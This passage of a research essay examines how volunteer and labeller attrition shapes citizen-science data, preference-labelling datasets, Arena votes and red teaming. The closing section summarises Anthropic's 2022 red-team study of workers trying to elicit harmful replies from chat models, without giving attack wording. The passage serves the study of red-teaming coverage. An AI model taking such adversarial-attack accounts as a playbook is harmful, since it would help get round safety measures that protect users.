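These gaps make it hard to tell when someone has left. A project that counted people as lost after a week of inactivity would include some of its most active contributors, who were only between visits. A longer wait would avoid that mistake, but the organiser would learn of real departures later, when those people might be harder to reach.

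Sauermann and Franzoni tried to find out which people were most likely to return. They had no background information on individuals, so they looked at whether people had joined early or late in a project's life. They found no consistent pattern across projects.

### Engagement profiles

Returning volunteers differ a great deal from one another. *Finding Volunteers' Engagement Profiles in Human Computation for Citizen Science Projects* (Ponciano and Brasileiro, 2015) covers two of the same projects over a much longer period, until both closed in September 2012. The 2010 version of Galaxy Zoo, which asked people about the shapes of galaxies, had 86,413 participants. The Milky Way Project, which asked people to draw ellipses around bubbles in images of gas and dust, had 23,889. The analysis included only people who were active on at least two days and had joined before the last quarter of the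 project, which left 23,547 volunteers from Galaxy Zoo and 6,093 from the Milky Way Project.

Ponciano and Brasileiro measured each volunteer in four ways:

- The activity ratio is the number of active days divided by the number of days from the first active day to the last.
- The relative activity duration is the length of that same period divided by the time from the volunteer's arrival to the end of the project.
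- Daily devoted time is the average number of hours worked on an active day.
- Variation in periodicity is the standard deviation of the gaps between active days.

For example, someone who joined 500 days before the end and worked on 10 days spread over 400 has an activity ratio of 0.025 and a relative activity duration of 0.8. This person worked rarely but stayed for most of the project.

A clustering algorithm grouped people with similar measurements into five profiles in both projects. In each pair of figures below, the Milky Way Project comes before Galaxy Zoo.

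| Profile | Typical pattern | Share of volunteers | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardworking | Frequent, regular visits over a short period | 25%, 19% | 14%, 9% |
| Spasmodic | Intense but irregular activity over a short period | 17%, 15% | 13%, 12% |
| Persistent | Few active days spread over a long period | 13%, 16% | 40%, 46% |
| Lasting | Like persistent, but over a shorter period | 14%, 18% | 16%, 16% |
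| Moderate | Intermediate on all four measures | 30%, 31% | 18%, 17% |

The persistent group did the most work. In Galaxy Zoo, its members averaged 6.3 hours each over the whole project, compared with 1.1 hours for the hardworking group. These 3,783 volunteers were only about 4% of everyone who took part.

The profiles are only loosely separated. Ponciano and Brasileiro checked them with a statistic that compares how similar people are within groups and between groups. On the scale they used, 0.51 to 0.70 indicates a reasonable structure, and a value just below 0.51 indicates a weak one that could be artificial. Galaxy Zoo scored 0.51 and the Milky Way Project 0.53, so it is probably safer to read the five profiles as common patterns than as distinct kinds of person.

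Given these patterns, a four-week labelling drive would get a large part of its data from people who work intensely and then leave, while a website that collects votes for years would depend more on people who contribute occasionally. If these two groups have different tastes, the projects could reach different verdicts on the same AI answers, even though both recruited from the same public.

Leaving a project is also different from leaving a platform. Ponciano and Pereira (2019), in *Characterising Volunteers' Task Execution Patterns Across Projects on Multi-Project Citizen Science Platforms*, examined five platforms, including Zooniverse. Volunteers tended to try various projects but worked regularly, meaning on at least two different days, in only a few. Someone recorded as a one-time contributor to one project may be a sustained contributor to another on the same platform.

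Ponciano and Pereira also found that people who came from another project on the same platform tended to become more engaged than recruits from outside. People who go looking for a second project have already shown that they like this kind of work, so the finding doesn't show that the platform made them more loyal.

### Differences between projects

The seven projects of 2010 were fairly alike, and six of them concerned astronomy. Concentration varied much more across 63 Zooniverse projects, each measured for its first 100 days. The Gini coefficient was 0.54 for Microscopy Masters and 0.94 for Supernova Hunters. The typical registered volunteer made 3 classifications in some projects and 100 in another. Work was less concentrated on average in biomedical projects than in astronomy projects, with Gini coefficients of 0.67 and 0.82, but only three of the projects were biomedical.

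Supernova Hunters was unusually good at bringing volunteers back. Activity on most of the projects surged at launch and then declined rapidly, but activity on Supernova Hunters peaked every week, when it released a small batch of new images and emailed its volunteers. Eventually people began visiting the site before the email went out.

Yet this project had the most unequal contributions of all 63. A small, dedicated group arrived quickly and classified most of the images before others could. Its visitors were mainly men over 65, according to web analytics that could estimate age and sex for about half of users. A weekly deadline probably suits retired people better than people with jobs, although the subject may have attracted older men anyway.

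A high Gini coefficient of contributions is poor evidence that people are quitting, because it can equally come from a core of volunteers who keep returning. Retaining that core may make the pool narrower. This may do little harm when volunteers are classifying supernovae, but a pool of retired men might well disagree with a chatbot's users about whether a joke it made is offensive.

The share of women among volunteers also varied by subject. Between 2009 and 2013, more than 340,000 people made 54 million classifications in 17 Zooniverse projects. Judging by first names, about 30% of them were women, but the share was more than half in three wildlife and nature projects, including Snapshot Serengeti, and less than 20% in Planet Hunters and Galaxy Zoo.

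This imbalance may have arisen because women were less likely to hear about the astronomy projects, less likely to sign up, or more likely to leave after a first visit. An organiser could find out where it arose by comparing the share of women among sign-ups, first-time contributors and returners. If the share were 20% throughout, the imbalance would come from recruitment, and better retention would not correct it.

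### Practice, speed and accuracy

If the people who stay are better at the task, losing the others may improve the data. Sauermann and Franzoni could test part of this idea because their records included working time. The top 10% of contributors were faster in six of the seven projects and took on average 14% less time per classification. Their speed explains little of their output, which was higher mainly because they worked more hours.

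Top contributors' faster pace also seems to have come from practice. They were typically no faster than others on their first day in a project, but they sped up over later visits. If the people who stayed had been naturally quick, they should have been faster from the first day.

Accuracy needs a separate check because people can work faster by taking less care. The same comparison would work for accuracy if the project included some images with known answers. The organiser could compare the first-day accuracy of people who later returned with that of people who did not, and any difference would come from who stays. Tracking the returners' accuracy over later visits would show how much they improved. These two measurements correspond to the two terms of Price's theorem.

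If volunteers who return are no more accurate than others on the first day but improve with practice, the project loses someone it could have trained whenever a volunteer leaves. If they are more accurate from the start, departures raise the average accuracy, and persuading everyone to stay might lower it.

Practice is harder to interpret when a question has no right answer. A labeller who has compared 5,000 chatbot replies may have become more careful, or may have learned to favour a certain format and choose it quickly. In either case, the activity record would show an experienced person working at a good pace.

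### Churn in volunteer computing

Records from volunteer computing show what happens to a project when it needs only the volume of work that contributors supply.

SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial technology, began in May 1999. Heavy news coverage for about a year brought it to a peak of roughly a million active participants. The number gradually declined once the coverage subsided (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025, *SETI@home*). Between 2006 and 2020 the number of active computers fell from 350,000 to 140,000.

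Over the same period, SETI@home's computing power rose sixfold. The average active computer was doing 15 times as much work, thanks to faster processors and to graphics cards that could run the calculations. Public rankings of volunteers also led some people to run the program on more computers or buy powerful new ones. This was a success for SETI@home, but a preference dataset that grew sixfold while losing 60% of its labellers would reflect fewer points of view.

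Cumulative totals can hide such a decline because they can only go up, no matter how many people stop taking part. *Status of the UC-Berkeley SETI Efforts* (2011) reports that SETI@home attracted over five million participants in ten years, several times the number active at its peak. The statistics page of World Community Grid (2026), another volunteer computing project, lists 819,837 members and 7.7 million devices over its whole history.

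Anderson and Fedak (2006), in *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, measured how long computers stayed with SETI@home. They took computers that had made no contact for at least a month and counted the days between each one's first and last contact. The average was 91 days. This is an underestimate because it leaves out computers still active, many of which had presumably been taking part for a long time.

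When arrivals and departures balance, a simple formula connects lifetime with the size of the pool:

active computers = arrivals per day × average lifetime in days

To keep 330,000 computers active with an average lifetime of 91 days, a project would need about 3,600 new ones every day. If each stayed twice as long, half as many arrivals would be enough. Better retention and faster recruitment are therefore interchangeable for computing power, but not for human judgment. A pool of 1,000 labellers who each stay for a year will draw on far fewer people over time than one whose members each stay for a month, and its members will have more time to develop shared habits.

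The records are kept by computer, so a computer can drop out of them while its owner keeps contributing. Someone who resets the program appears to leave and be replaced by a newcomer. In the 2006 data, 73% of users had a single computer, but 59% of the computers belonged to people who had more than one. The two largest contributors had 2,987 and 1,783 computers. Similarly, if a website recognised anonymous voters only by their browser, a regular visitor who bought a new phone would be counted as one person leaving and another joining.

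Most projects of this kind run on BOINC, a free software platform that grew out of the same Berkeley research group. Anderson (2019) reports in *BOINC* that the number of volunteers fell from about a million around 2000 to about 200,000. Intel, HTC and Samsung each promoted a version of the software under their own brand, but there was no significant long-term increase in volunteers. Surveys found that most remaining volunteers were male, middle-aged and working in information technology.

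The largest surge came in 2020, when Folding@home, which simulates the movements of proteins, began simulating those of the virus that causes COVID-19. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) describes a rise from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months. At its peak, the network had about five times the performance of the fastest conventional supercomputer of the time.

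There is less evidence on what followed, and it comes from volunteers' forums. In *How many people are really contributing to F@H?* (2025), a forum moderator put the number of active users at around 6,500. This is a count of people, many of whom may run several machines, so it isn't directly comparable with the million devices of 2020.

One team's records show the change more clearly. StefanR5R, in *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026*, gives a peak of 1,481 active users in one day, in April 2020. A 2026 thread with the same title on another forum appears to cover the same team, since the team there was trying to beat the same monthly record. It had about 40 active members a day in January 2026 and was slightly ahead of the pace needed for its best month ever. As with SETI@home, output held up after nearly all the contributors had left.

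### Replication and quorum

Volunteer computing projects expect computers to disappear and to make mistakes. Some machines overheat, some run faulty versions of the program, and a few owners fake results to climb the rankings. The usual protection is replication, in which several computers do the same job. BOINC does this in five steps:

1. The server makes two copies of a job and sends them to computers that belong to different volunteers.
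2. Each computer does the calculation and returns its result before a deadline.
3. The server compares the results. SETI@home allowed for small rounding differences between processors, so two frequencies had to agree to within 0.1 hertz and two measurements of power to within 1%.
4. If the results match, the server accepts them. If they differ, or if one never arrives, it sends another copy to a different volunteer's computer.
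5. The server repeats this until enough results match or it reaches a limit on the number of copies.

The quorum is the number of matching results the server requires. Einstein@Home, which looks for pulsars, used a quorum of three in its first year and then reduced it to two, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013). Volunteers' computers typically have two weeks to return a result. If a volunteer has left by then, another computer does the same calculation, so the departure only delays the result.

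The method works well because computers' errors are often independent. If two machines are each wrong on 1% of jobs, independently, both are wrong on one job in 10,000. On about 2% of jobs one machine is right and the other wrong, and a third has to decide. If wrong results always matched, the server would accept the error whenever both machines were wrong, and also whenever the third machine was wrong, which would add about two more errors per 10,000 jobs. In practice faulty machines will often produce different wrong numbers, which the server will reject because they don't match.

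Running every job twice halves the useful computing power, so BOINC can check reliable computers less often. The server counts how many results in a row from each computer have matched another computer's. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that computer's jobs, and fewer as the count rises. In SETI@home, a computer that failed a check had all its jobs duplicated again until it had returned a number of valid results. Korpela and colleagues report that this approach cut the overhead of duplication to a few percent.

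Even results from separate computers may not be independent. Some simulations magnify tiny rounding differences until two correct results no longer match. BOINC can then limit the comparison to computers with similar hardware and software, whose results are identical. But a fault common to all computers of that type would pass the check, because every copy would contain the same error.

Drop-off can also change the collective judgment when people who share a view leave. Suppose half of those who signed up to label chatbot replies consider a certain joke harmful, but many of that half leave, and only 20% of the remaining labellers think so. Two people label each joke, and if they disagree, a third decides. The original pool would label the joke harmful 50% of the time, and the remaining pool about 10% of the time.

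So the departures changed the average opinion by 30 points and the quorum's verdict by 40. Replication increased the effect of selective attrition because each comparison favors whichever view is already more common, and a bigger quorum drawn from the same pool would increase it further.

As in the iced-coffee example, the departures would also make the labels look more consistent. Two people from the original pool would agree about the joke 50% of the time, while two from the remaining pool would agree 68% of the time. The organiser might attribute the increase to clearer instructions or more careful work.

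Checking people's answers less once they are trusted would carry the same risk as reliability scores. On contested questions, labellers with the majority view would soon earn trust by matching others, while those in the minority would still need people who disagree with them to confirm their answers.

Replication still helps catch slips, such as clicking the wrong button or misreading a word, because a second labeller is unlikely to make the same mistake on the same item. For questions with a right answer, catching slips is often most of what an organiser needs.

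### What activity logs cannot show

The Zooniverse datasets are large, but they don't include the answers that volunteers gave. Sauermann and Franzoni had each person's working time and number of classifications for each day. Each entry in Ponciano and Brasileiro's data listed a project, a task, a volunteer and a time. Without the answers, neither dataset can show whether the 73% who never came back classified the images differently from the 27% who did.

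Because several volunteers see each image, a platform that keeps their answers could compare the first-day answers of people who later returned with those of people who did not, on the same images. A consistent difference would be direct evidence of selective attrition after the first visit. Neither group would have had much practice yet, so practice would have little effect on the comparison.

It would still miss anyone who signed up and never started, as well as views that people formed later. A volunteer might answer like everyone else on the first day, come to dislike the choices on offer after a month, and stop. Another might stop in the same week because of a new job. Both logs would end with a date of last activity, so the project would have to ask the volunteers why they left.

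## Participation records from preference labelling and model-comparison votes

The public record of participation in preference labelling is patchy, although it should be easier to study than citizen science because projects have to keep people's answers to use them. The fullest accounts of how small cores of contributors formed come from two early projects, one at Anthropic in 2022 and one run by volunteers in 2023. More recent evidence comes from votes comparing AI models and a large dataset that Meta collected in 2025.

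### Anthropic's select workers

In 2022 Anthropic trained an early chat assistant on roughly 160,000 human comparisons. Workers held open-ended conversations with a language model, which offered two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply or, when their task was to attack the model, the more harmful one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain how the team chose its workers:

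1. The team invited US workers on Mechanical Turk who held the site's "Masters" qualification.
2. It picked out the most prolific, roughly 20 people who together had supplied about 80% of the data.
3. It assessed these people, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were.
4. It put those who did well on a list of "select" workers and kept working with them throughout the research.
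5. It sent select workers high-priority tasks on a regular basis. This group came to number around 30, about half of them hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, after a similarly light check.

The team shortlisted people by the volume of their work, then screened them to decide who stayed on the list. Someone who judged replies very well for one afternoon and never returned could not reach step 3, and neither could someone who stayed for months but held only a few conversations a week. The team banned a few people for very poor work but never assessed most of the others.

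In step 5, the team gave the select workers a further advantage by offering them tasks more regularly than it did everyone else. A large share of the later data therefore reflects the team's choices as well as a worker's enthusiasm.

When the team drew up its shortlist, the effective number of contributors was at most about 31. It was probably lower, because that figure assumes that the 20 people who supplied 80% of the data contributed equally and that the rest came from a huge number of people who gave one judgment each.

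Pay affected volume too. The select group had similar numbers of workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80–85% of a week's comparisons. Anthropic paid them by the task, which encouraged quick conversations, and paid Upwork workers by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers also tended to take on more work. Even without anyone leaving, the average Mechanical Turk worker in the group therefore had four to six times as much influence on the data as the average Upwork worker.

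Bai and colleagues at Anthropic screened workers on their writing because they guessed that good writers would also judge well, and because writing was easier to check. They checked the workers' labels only afterwards. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor, but they suspect that these comparisons were harder than the rest of the data.

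An agreement rate of 63% has more than one possible explanation. Two people who each pick the better reply 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on about 63% of comparisons. Two careful people with different tastes might also agree that often.

Screening out workers with low agreement scores could have made things worse, because it would have removed some of those whose conversations the team valued most. When the team had workers review one another's conversations, people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. As conversations became more sophisticated, it was harder to say which reply was better.

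An anonymous survey gives some idea of how the select workers differed from the general group, who mostly did red-teaming tasks and worked less regularly.

| | General workers (115) | Select workers (28) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 45 or over | 39% | 11% |
| High school or some college | 35% | 18% |
| Women | 52% | 46% |
| White | 82% | 68% |

The select workers were younger and had more formal education. This may have little to do with who persisted, since half of them came from a different marketplace. With only 28 people, each person also accounts for almost 4 percentage points. Because the survey was anonymous, the team could not link the answers to anyone's labels.

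A small core had practical advantages. The team talked to its select workers every day on Slack, where they discussed difficult cases and reported software faults. That is hard to do with thousands of people who each stay for an hour. But workers who settle difficult cases together will probably come to share a standard, which makes their judgments less independent.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, relied on about 40 contractors. Their effective number would have been about 40 if they had shared the work equally, and lower if they had not. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that OpenAI selected labellers who agreed with one another 76% of the time. They also report that about half of the labellers were Filipino or Bangladeshi and that most were aged 25 to 34.

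OpenAI's 76% measures agreement among labellers, while Anthropic's 63% measures agreement between labellers and researchers, so the higher figure doesn't show that OpenAI's labellers were better. Selecting labellers for agreement also raises the agreement rate, whether it removes careless workers or thoughtful dissenters.

### OpenAssistant's unfinished conversations

Volunteers built OpenAssistant in 2023 as a public alternative to commercial laboratories' private datasets. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 people completed more than 625,000 tasks, about 46 each on average.

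The organisers expected people to leave and designed the work to allow for this. They divided every conversation into single steps. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, another replied in the role of the AI assistant, and a third continued as the user. Other volunteers checked each message for quality and ranked competing replies. Several people could answer the same message, so each conversation branched into a tree. If a volunteer quit after writing one reply, that reply was still usable, and somebody else took the next step.

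Even so, most trees never grew. Of 66,497 trees, 10,968 were complete (16%), and 52,159 still consisted of a single prompt (78%).

The 52,159 prompts left waiting mostly reflect a mismatch between the tasks people liked and the tasks the project needed, rather than mass abandonment. Writing prompts was so popular that the organisers ran a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Under the settings Kilcher and colleagues list, a full tree had nine messages and each reply needed three reviews, so completing a tree from one waiting prompt took eight replies and 24 reviews, plus the rankings. Completing all the waiting prompts would have taken about 1.7 million tasks, well over twice what the volunteers did in total.

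The mismatch affected whose work counted, because Kilcher and colleagues recommend the completed trees for most training purposes. A volunteer who wrote 50 prompts and lost the lottery every time would be missing from that version of the data, despite being more active than the average member. A project designed to survive attrition keeps each piece of work, but other people still need to build on it.

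As in other volunteer projects, a small number of heavy users supplied much of the dataset. Volunteers earned points for each task and competed on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. They earned extra points for replies that other volunteers ranked highly and could lose points for replies that others voted down. The system therefore rewarded people for completing more tasks and for writing replies that other active volunteers liked.

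Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data probably over-represent the values and interests of the most engaged users. They limited this in the rankings by combining several people's opinions, so one heavy user could not settle a ranking alone. A heavy user could still write a large share of the replies that others ranked.

In a survey of these volunteers, 89.1% of respondents were male and the median age was 26. Only 270 people responded, about 2% of the volunteers. The organisers had announced the survey on the project's Discord chat server, and Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured people who were active there at the time. More than 95% of respondents were glad they had contributed, but anyone who had left in frustration was unlikely to have seen the survey.

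The survey is therefore unrepresentative of everyone who signed up, but it may better represent the people who shaped the data, because active members were more likely to answer and also did more of the work. Confirming this would require matching survey answers to contributions.

### Votes on Arena

Arena's voters are also unpaid. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed its public vote log for May 2023 to August 2024, when the site was called Chatbot Arena. The log has 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, an average of fewer than four votes each.

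Chen and colleagues concentrated on 1.26 million Arena votes comparing two models whose versions never changed. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of these votes, and the 6% that appeared over a span of at least a month cast 29%. On Zooniverse, volunteers who returned on another day did 85% of the work. The two measures of returning differ, but brief visitors seem to have had much more influence on Arena than on Zooniverse.

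Arena derived each identifier from the voter's network address, so identifiers don't always match individual people. Everyone in an office or university may share one address and look like a single prolific voter, which makes voting seem more concentrated than it was. Someone who votes at home, at work and on a phone may look like three people who each came once, which makes voting seem less concentrated.

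The 6% isn't a retention rate either. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and the log ends in mid-August, so people who arrived in the last few weeks could not have reached a full month.

Unlike the Zooniverse datasets, the Arena log includes people's answers, so it can show whether frequent voters judge differently. Besides choosing a winner or a tie, voters could click "both are bad". On the same pairs of unchanged models, the share who did so rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Chen and colleagues got similar results after allowing for the prompts' language and difficulty, and after removing the most active 1% of identifiers.

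Part of the rise came from continuing contributors whose judgments changed, the change captured by the second term of Price's theorem. Among identifiers seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Newcomers became harsher too. The chance that a voter's first recorded vote was "both are bad" was 1.25 points higher for each month later that the voter arrived. Chen and colleagues think that better AI models raised everyone's expectations, though people may also have begun to read the answers more closely.

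Within any one month, voters who had already cast at least ten votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely than others to reject both answers. They may have grown stricter with practice, or stricter people may have been more likely to keep voting. Even if these experienced voters cast half of all votes, replacing them with people who voted like the rest would lower the overall share of votes rejecting both answers by only about 1.3 percentage points.

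In the first seven and a half months of 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by about 14 points, but among voters who picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. A changing pool of voters can therefore distort judgments about whether an answer is good enough while barely affecting which of two answers wins.

This matters for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in chat products, where users judge one answer at a time. If those users behave like Arena's voters, ratings of an unchanged model will fall, and a developer might look for a fault that doesn't exist. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from other unchanged models and subtracted it from the model's own figure, which cut the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

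The vote log ends in August 2024, so it doesn't cover Arena's voters in 2026. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports over 3 million votes and "millions of participants" for the site. Even if only two million people had voted, they would have averaged about 1.5 votes each, well below the average per identifier in the earlier log, so the count of participants probably includes many visitors who never voted.

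### Smaller arenas

Summary figures from other voting sites can easily hide how much of the voting comes from a few users. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a site where people compare 3D models made by AI. Its 8,096 users cast 123,243 votes, with a median of 8 each and an average of 15.2. Only 3.7% of users cast more than 50 votes, which the paper presents as a sign of broad engagement rather than reliance on a few "super voters".

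The published figures don't establish what share of the votes came from very active users. About 300 people cast more than 50 votes each, so together they supplied at least 15,300 votes, or 12% of the total. They could have supplied about 65% if everyone else voted as little as the published ranges and the median allow.

Sites also discard votes. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day event, held online and at a conference on language models, where visitors compared answers from two anonymous models. The organisers counted a vote only if the person had enough time to read both answers, and they ignored browsers whose votes mostly failed this test. They also removed votes they considered noisy. They kept 1,291 of the 1,685 ordinary votes (77%).

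Voters passed 100 of 102 separate attention checks, in which one of the two answers was off-topic. Many of the discarded votes may therefore have come from people who were quick rather than careless. Zooniverse's most active volunteers also worked faster than others, so a minimum time that suits first-time visitors could wrongly exclude practised ones.

### Community Alignment

Contributions to Meta's Community Alignment dataset are much less concentrated than those to Anthropic's. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, hired people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a labelling vendor, at $28 to $90 an hour. In each conversation, a labeller chose the best of four AI answers at two to four successive turns. The February 2026 version of the dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people.

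The median labeller made 67 comparisons and the average was 65. When a few people do far more than everyone else, the average is usually well above the median, as it was on 3D Arena. The busiest labeller completed 249 conversations, which even at four comparisons each would be 996 comparisons, or 0.4% of the dataset.

This limit on any one person's share means that the effective number of contributors is at least about 234, the value it would have if 234 people had made 996 comparisons each and nobody else had made any. The true number must be far higher, since half the labellers made at least 67 comparisons. At Anthropic in 2022, the effective number was at most about 31.

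Labellers had little time to drop out, because Zhang and colleagues collected the data in two waves, lasting 26 days in the spring of 2025 and 19 days in the autumn. The even distribution shows what a short, paid project can achieve, but not whether the same people would have stayed for a year.

The important losses came earlier, between invitation and completed work. The vendor could usually invite people with the intended mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups, but it had trouble getting them to annotate. Zhang and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of men and women, but 69% of the Indian labellers were men. People over 55 struggled so much with the software that they needed help by live video call, and their work was often late or incomplete.

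Some older people accepted the invitation but struggled with the tool, so an organiser who looked only at the finished dataset might wrongly conclude that older people weren't interested. A simpler screen might have kept these participants, but a reminder or higher pay would not have solved the problem.

Screening removed more people. Every labeller first did ten training tasks, some of which contained a hidden test. For example, a prompt might ask for a school science essay, but only one of the four answers would be an essay, while the others covered a cruise, a recipe and a joke. Anyone who failed two or more tests had to leave. Auditors also read labellers' written reasons for their choices and removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons or appeared to have used AI to write them. In total, the project removed more than 350 people.

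These checks have an advantage over screening for agreement because a labeller with unusual values could pass them by paying attention and explaining each choice. The instructions told people to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. But the vendor required everyone to know some English, which excluded people who speak none before the work began. The explanations also had to be in English, even from people who labelled answers in Hindi or Portuguese.

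To correct the imbalance, Zhang and colleagues aimed the second wave at groups that were scarce in the first. They also selected a subset for each country, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Together these subsets contain 2,215 people, so a researcher who uses only them excludes 39% of the labellers. Requiring at least ten conversations per person reduces the balanced group to 1,850.

Balancing the pool by background may not balance its opinions. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, Zhang and colleagues found large differences in the values people preferred in AI answers. Nearly all of this variation was within countries. Losing half the Italian labellers might therefore matter less than losing the more traditional labellers in every country.

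Keeping those traditional labellers would achieve little if all the available answers expressed the same values. When 21 language models each produced four answers in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values. Without such an answer, people who differ on tradition can't show it in their choices, so by the covariance identity, losing some of them wouldn't change the result on that question. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%, and the project used this method to collect its data.

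Researchers could also use Community Alignment to look for selective attrition directly. The dataset shows which choices came from the same person, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers could therefore compare how labellers who did five conversations and those who did a hundred judged the same prompts. PRISM, an earlier public dataset that also links choices to each of its 1,500 labellers, has a median of only six conversations per labeller, which leaves less to compare.

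### What developers disclose

Community Alignment is a research dataset, and its labellers may have little in common with the people who rate answers for commercial products. Those commercial workforces are much harder to study, because the training summaries that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 don't give their size. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers had reported roughly how many people were in its core group of labellers and what share of the data they produced.

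Even the 2022 figures are incomplete. Zhang and colleagues list 115 labellers for Anthropic's public dataset, but that is the number of general workers who answered the demographic survey, so it seems to omit the 28 select workers who also answered it. Because the dataset doesn't identify who made each choice, outsiders can't count the labellers or check whether the 20 most prolific ones had different preferences from the rest.

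Even less is known about people who give feedback while using a chatbot. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a ChatGPT screen with a request to choose between two replies, and they presume OpenAI trains reward models on such choices. To estimate any bias, an outsider would need to know how many people see this request, how many answer it, and whether those who ignore it would have chosen differently.

A company could publish much of the missing information without identifying anyone. It could state how many people it invited, how many started and how many were still working after a month, along with the share of comparisons made by the most active 1% and 10% of labellers. It could separate those who quit from those it or a vendor removed or laid off. Most usefully, it could report whether labellers who left early made different choices in their first week from those who stayed.

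## Participation records from AI red teaming

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a red team of 324 people in the United States who attacked Anthropic's models, 307 of them from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. The team made 38,961 attacks, and about 50 people made roughly 80% of them. Each of those 50 averaged about 620 attacks, and each of the others about 28. The effective number of contributors was at most about 77.

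In each attack, the worker chose a topic, tried to get a chat assistant to say something harmful, and picked the more harmful of two replies at every turn. The worker then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The team randomly assigned workers to 12 models in three sizes, each with four levels of safety measures.

The team also used many of these choices as preference data to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is. The team let workers decide for themselves what "harmful" meant. The 50 prolific workers therefore probably had the most influence on what the scoring model treated as harmful, as well as on which flaws the project found.

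Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, regardless of how inventive their attacks were, so the pay encouraged volume. Some reused a template and changed only a word or two each time, which let them finish more sets in an hour. Ganguli and colleagues consider these attacks low-quality data and blame the incentive. A few hundred attacks from one person may therefore contain only a handful of ideas.

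The 115 general workers in the anonymous survey described earlier came from this team of 324. Nobody can tell from their answers whether the prolific workers differed from the rest.

Some workers were also much more effective than average, and others much less. The team estimated effectiveness from the most harmful reply each person obtained in each conversation, as judged by the scoring model. People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks, their agreement with one another and with the attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

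### A check on prolific and skilled workers

A few unusual people could have distorted the main results, which compared the models. One result was that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other kinds did not. Ganguli and colleagues tested this with a statistical model that explains the outcome of each attack as a sum:

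outcome = worker's baseline + effect of the AI model's size and type + effect of how harmful the worker's plan was + effect of the recruitment platform + chance

Each worker has a separate baseline, which accounts for that person's skill. Without it, an AI model that happened to face a very skilled attacker more often than the other models did would look weaker than it was. The main results held after these adjustments.

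The check has limits even for comparing models. The team didn't drop anyone or cap anyone's attacks, so the prolific workers still supplied most of the evidence. Each person also had only one baseline, which can't represent someone who was good at attacking one type of model and poor at another.

More seriously, the check could use only the attacks people made, so it can't account for flaws that nobody looked for. The models' training data included computer code, yet no worker tried to obtain harmful code. Anthropic staff who tested the models informally also found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the 38,961 recorded attacks. Adjusting for who made the recorded attacks would not have revealed either omission.

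### How many people it takes to find a flaw

The risk of missing a flaw depends on how many people would notice it. If a share *p* of people would find a flaw and *n* people look, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose one person in 100 would notice a certain flaw. The chance that 300 people all miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 95%. With 50 people, that chance is only about 40%.

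| Share who would notice the flaw | 50 people | 300 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 40% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 26% | 86% |

Losing 250 of 300 people hardly changes the chance of finding an obvious flaw, but it greatly reduces the chance of finding one that is fairly hard to spot. Even all 300 would probably miss a very rare flaw.

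If each worker has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, all 324 workers together have a 96% chance of finding it, compared with 40% for the 50 most prolific alone. This assumes that people search independently and that a person's repeat attempts add nothing to the first. Under those assumptions, the less active workers were much more valuable to Anthropic than their 20% share of the attacks suggests.

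At the other extreme, each attack might have the same independent chance of finding the flaw, whoever makes it. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, the 31,000 or so attacks by the prolific workers would have about a 96% chance of finding it and the full set would have a 98% chance, so the less active workers would have added very little.

Real red teamers fall somewhere between these extremes. They learn from failure and change topics, so their later attempts add something, but they can't exploit a weakness in a language they don't speak. Those who reuse a template are close to the first extreme.

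Skill can make up for some of the people who drop out. For 50 people to have the same 95% chance of finding the flaw as 300, about 6% of them would have to be able to spot it, instead of 1%. That may be realistic if people keep going because they are good at finding flaws. It is less likely if they keep going because they have spare time or can complete paid tasks quickly.

### DEF CON and other public contests

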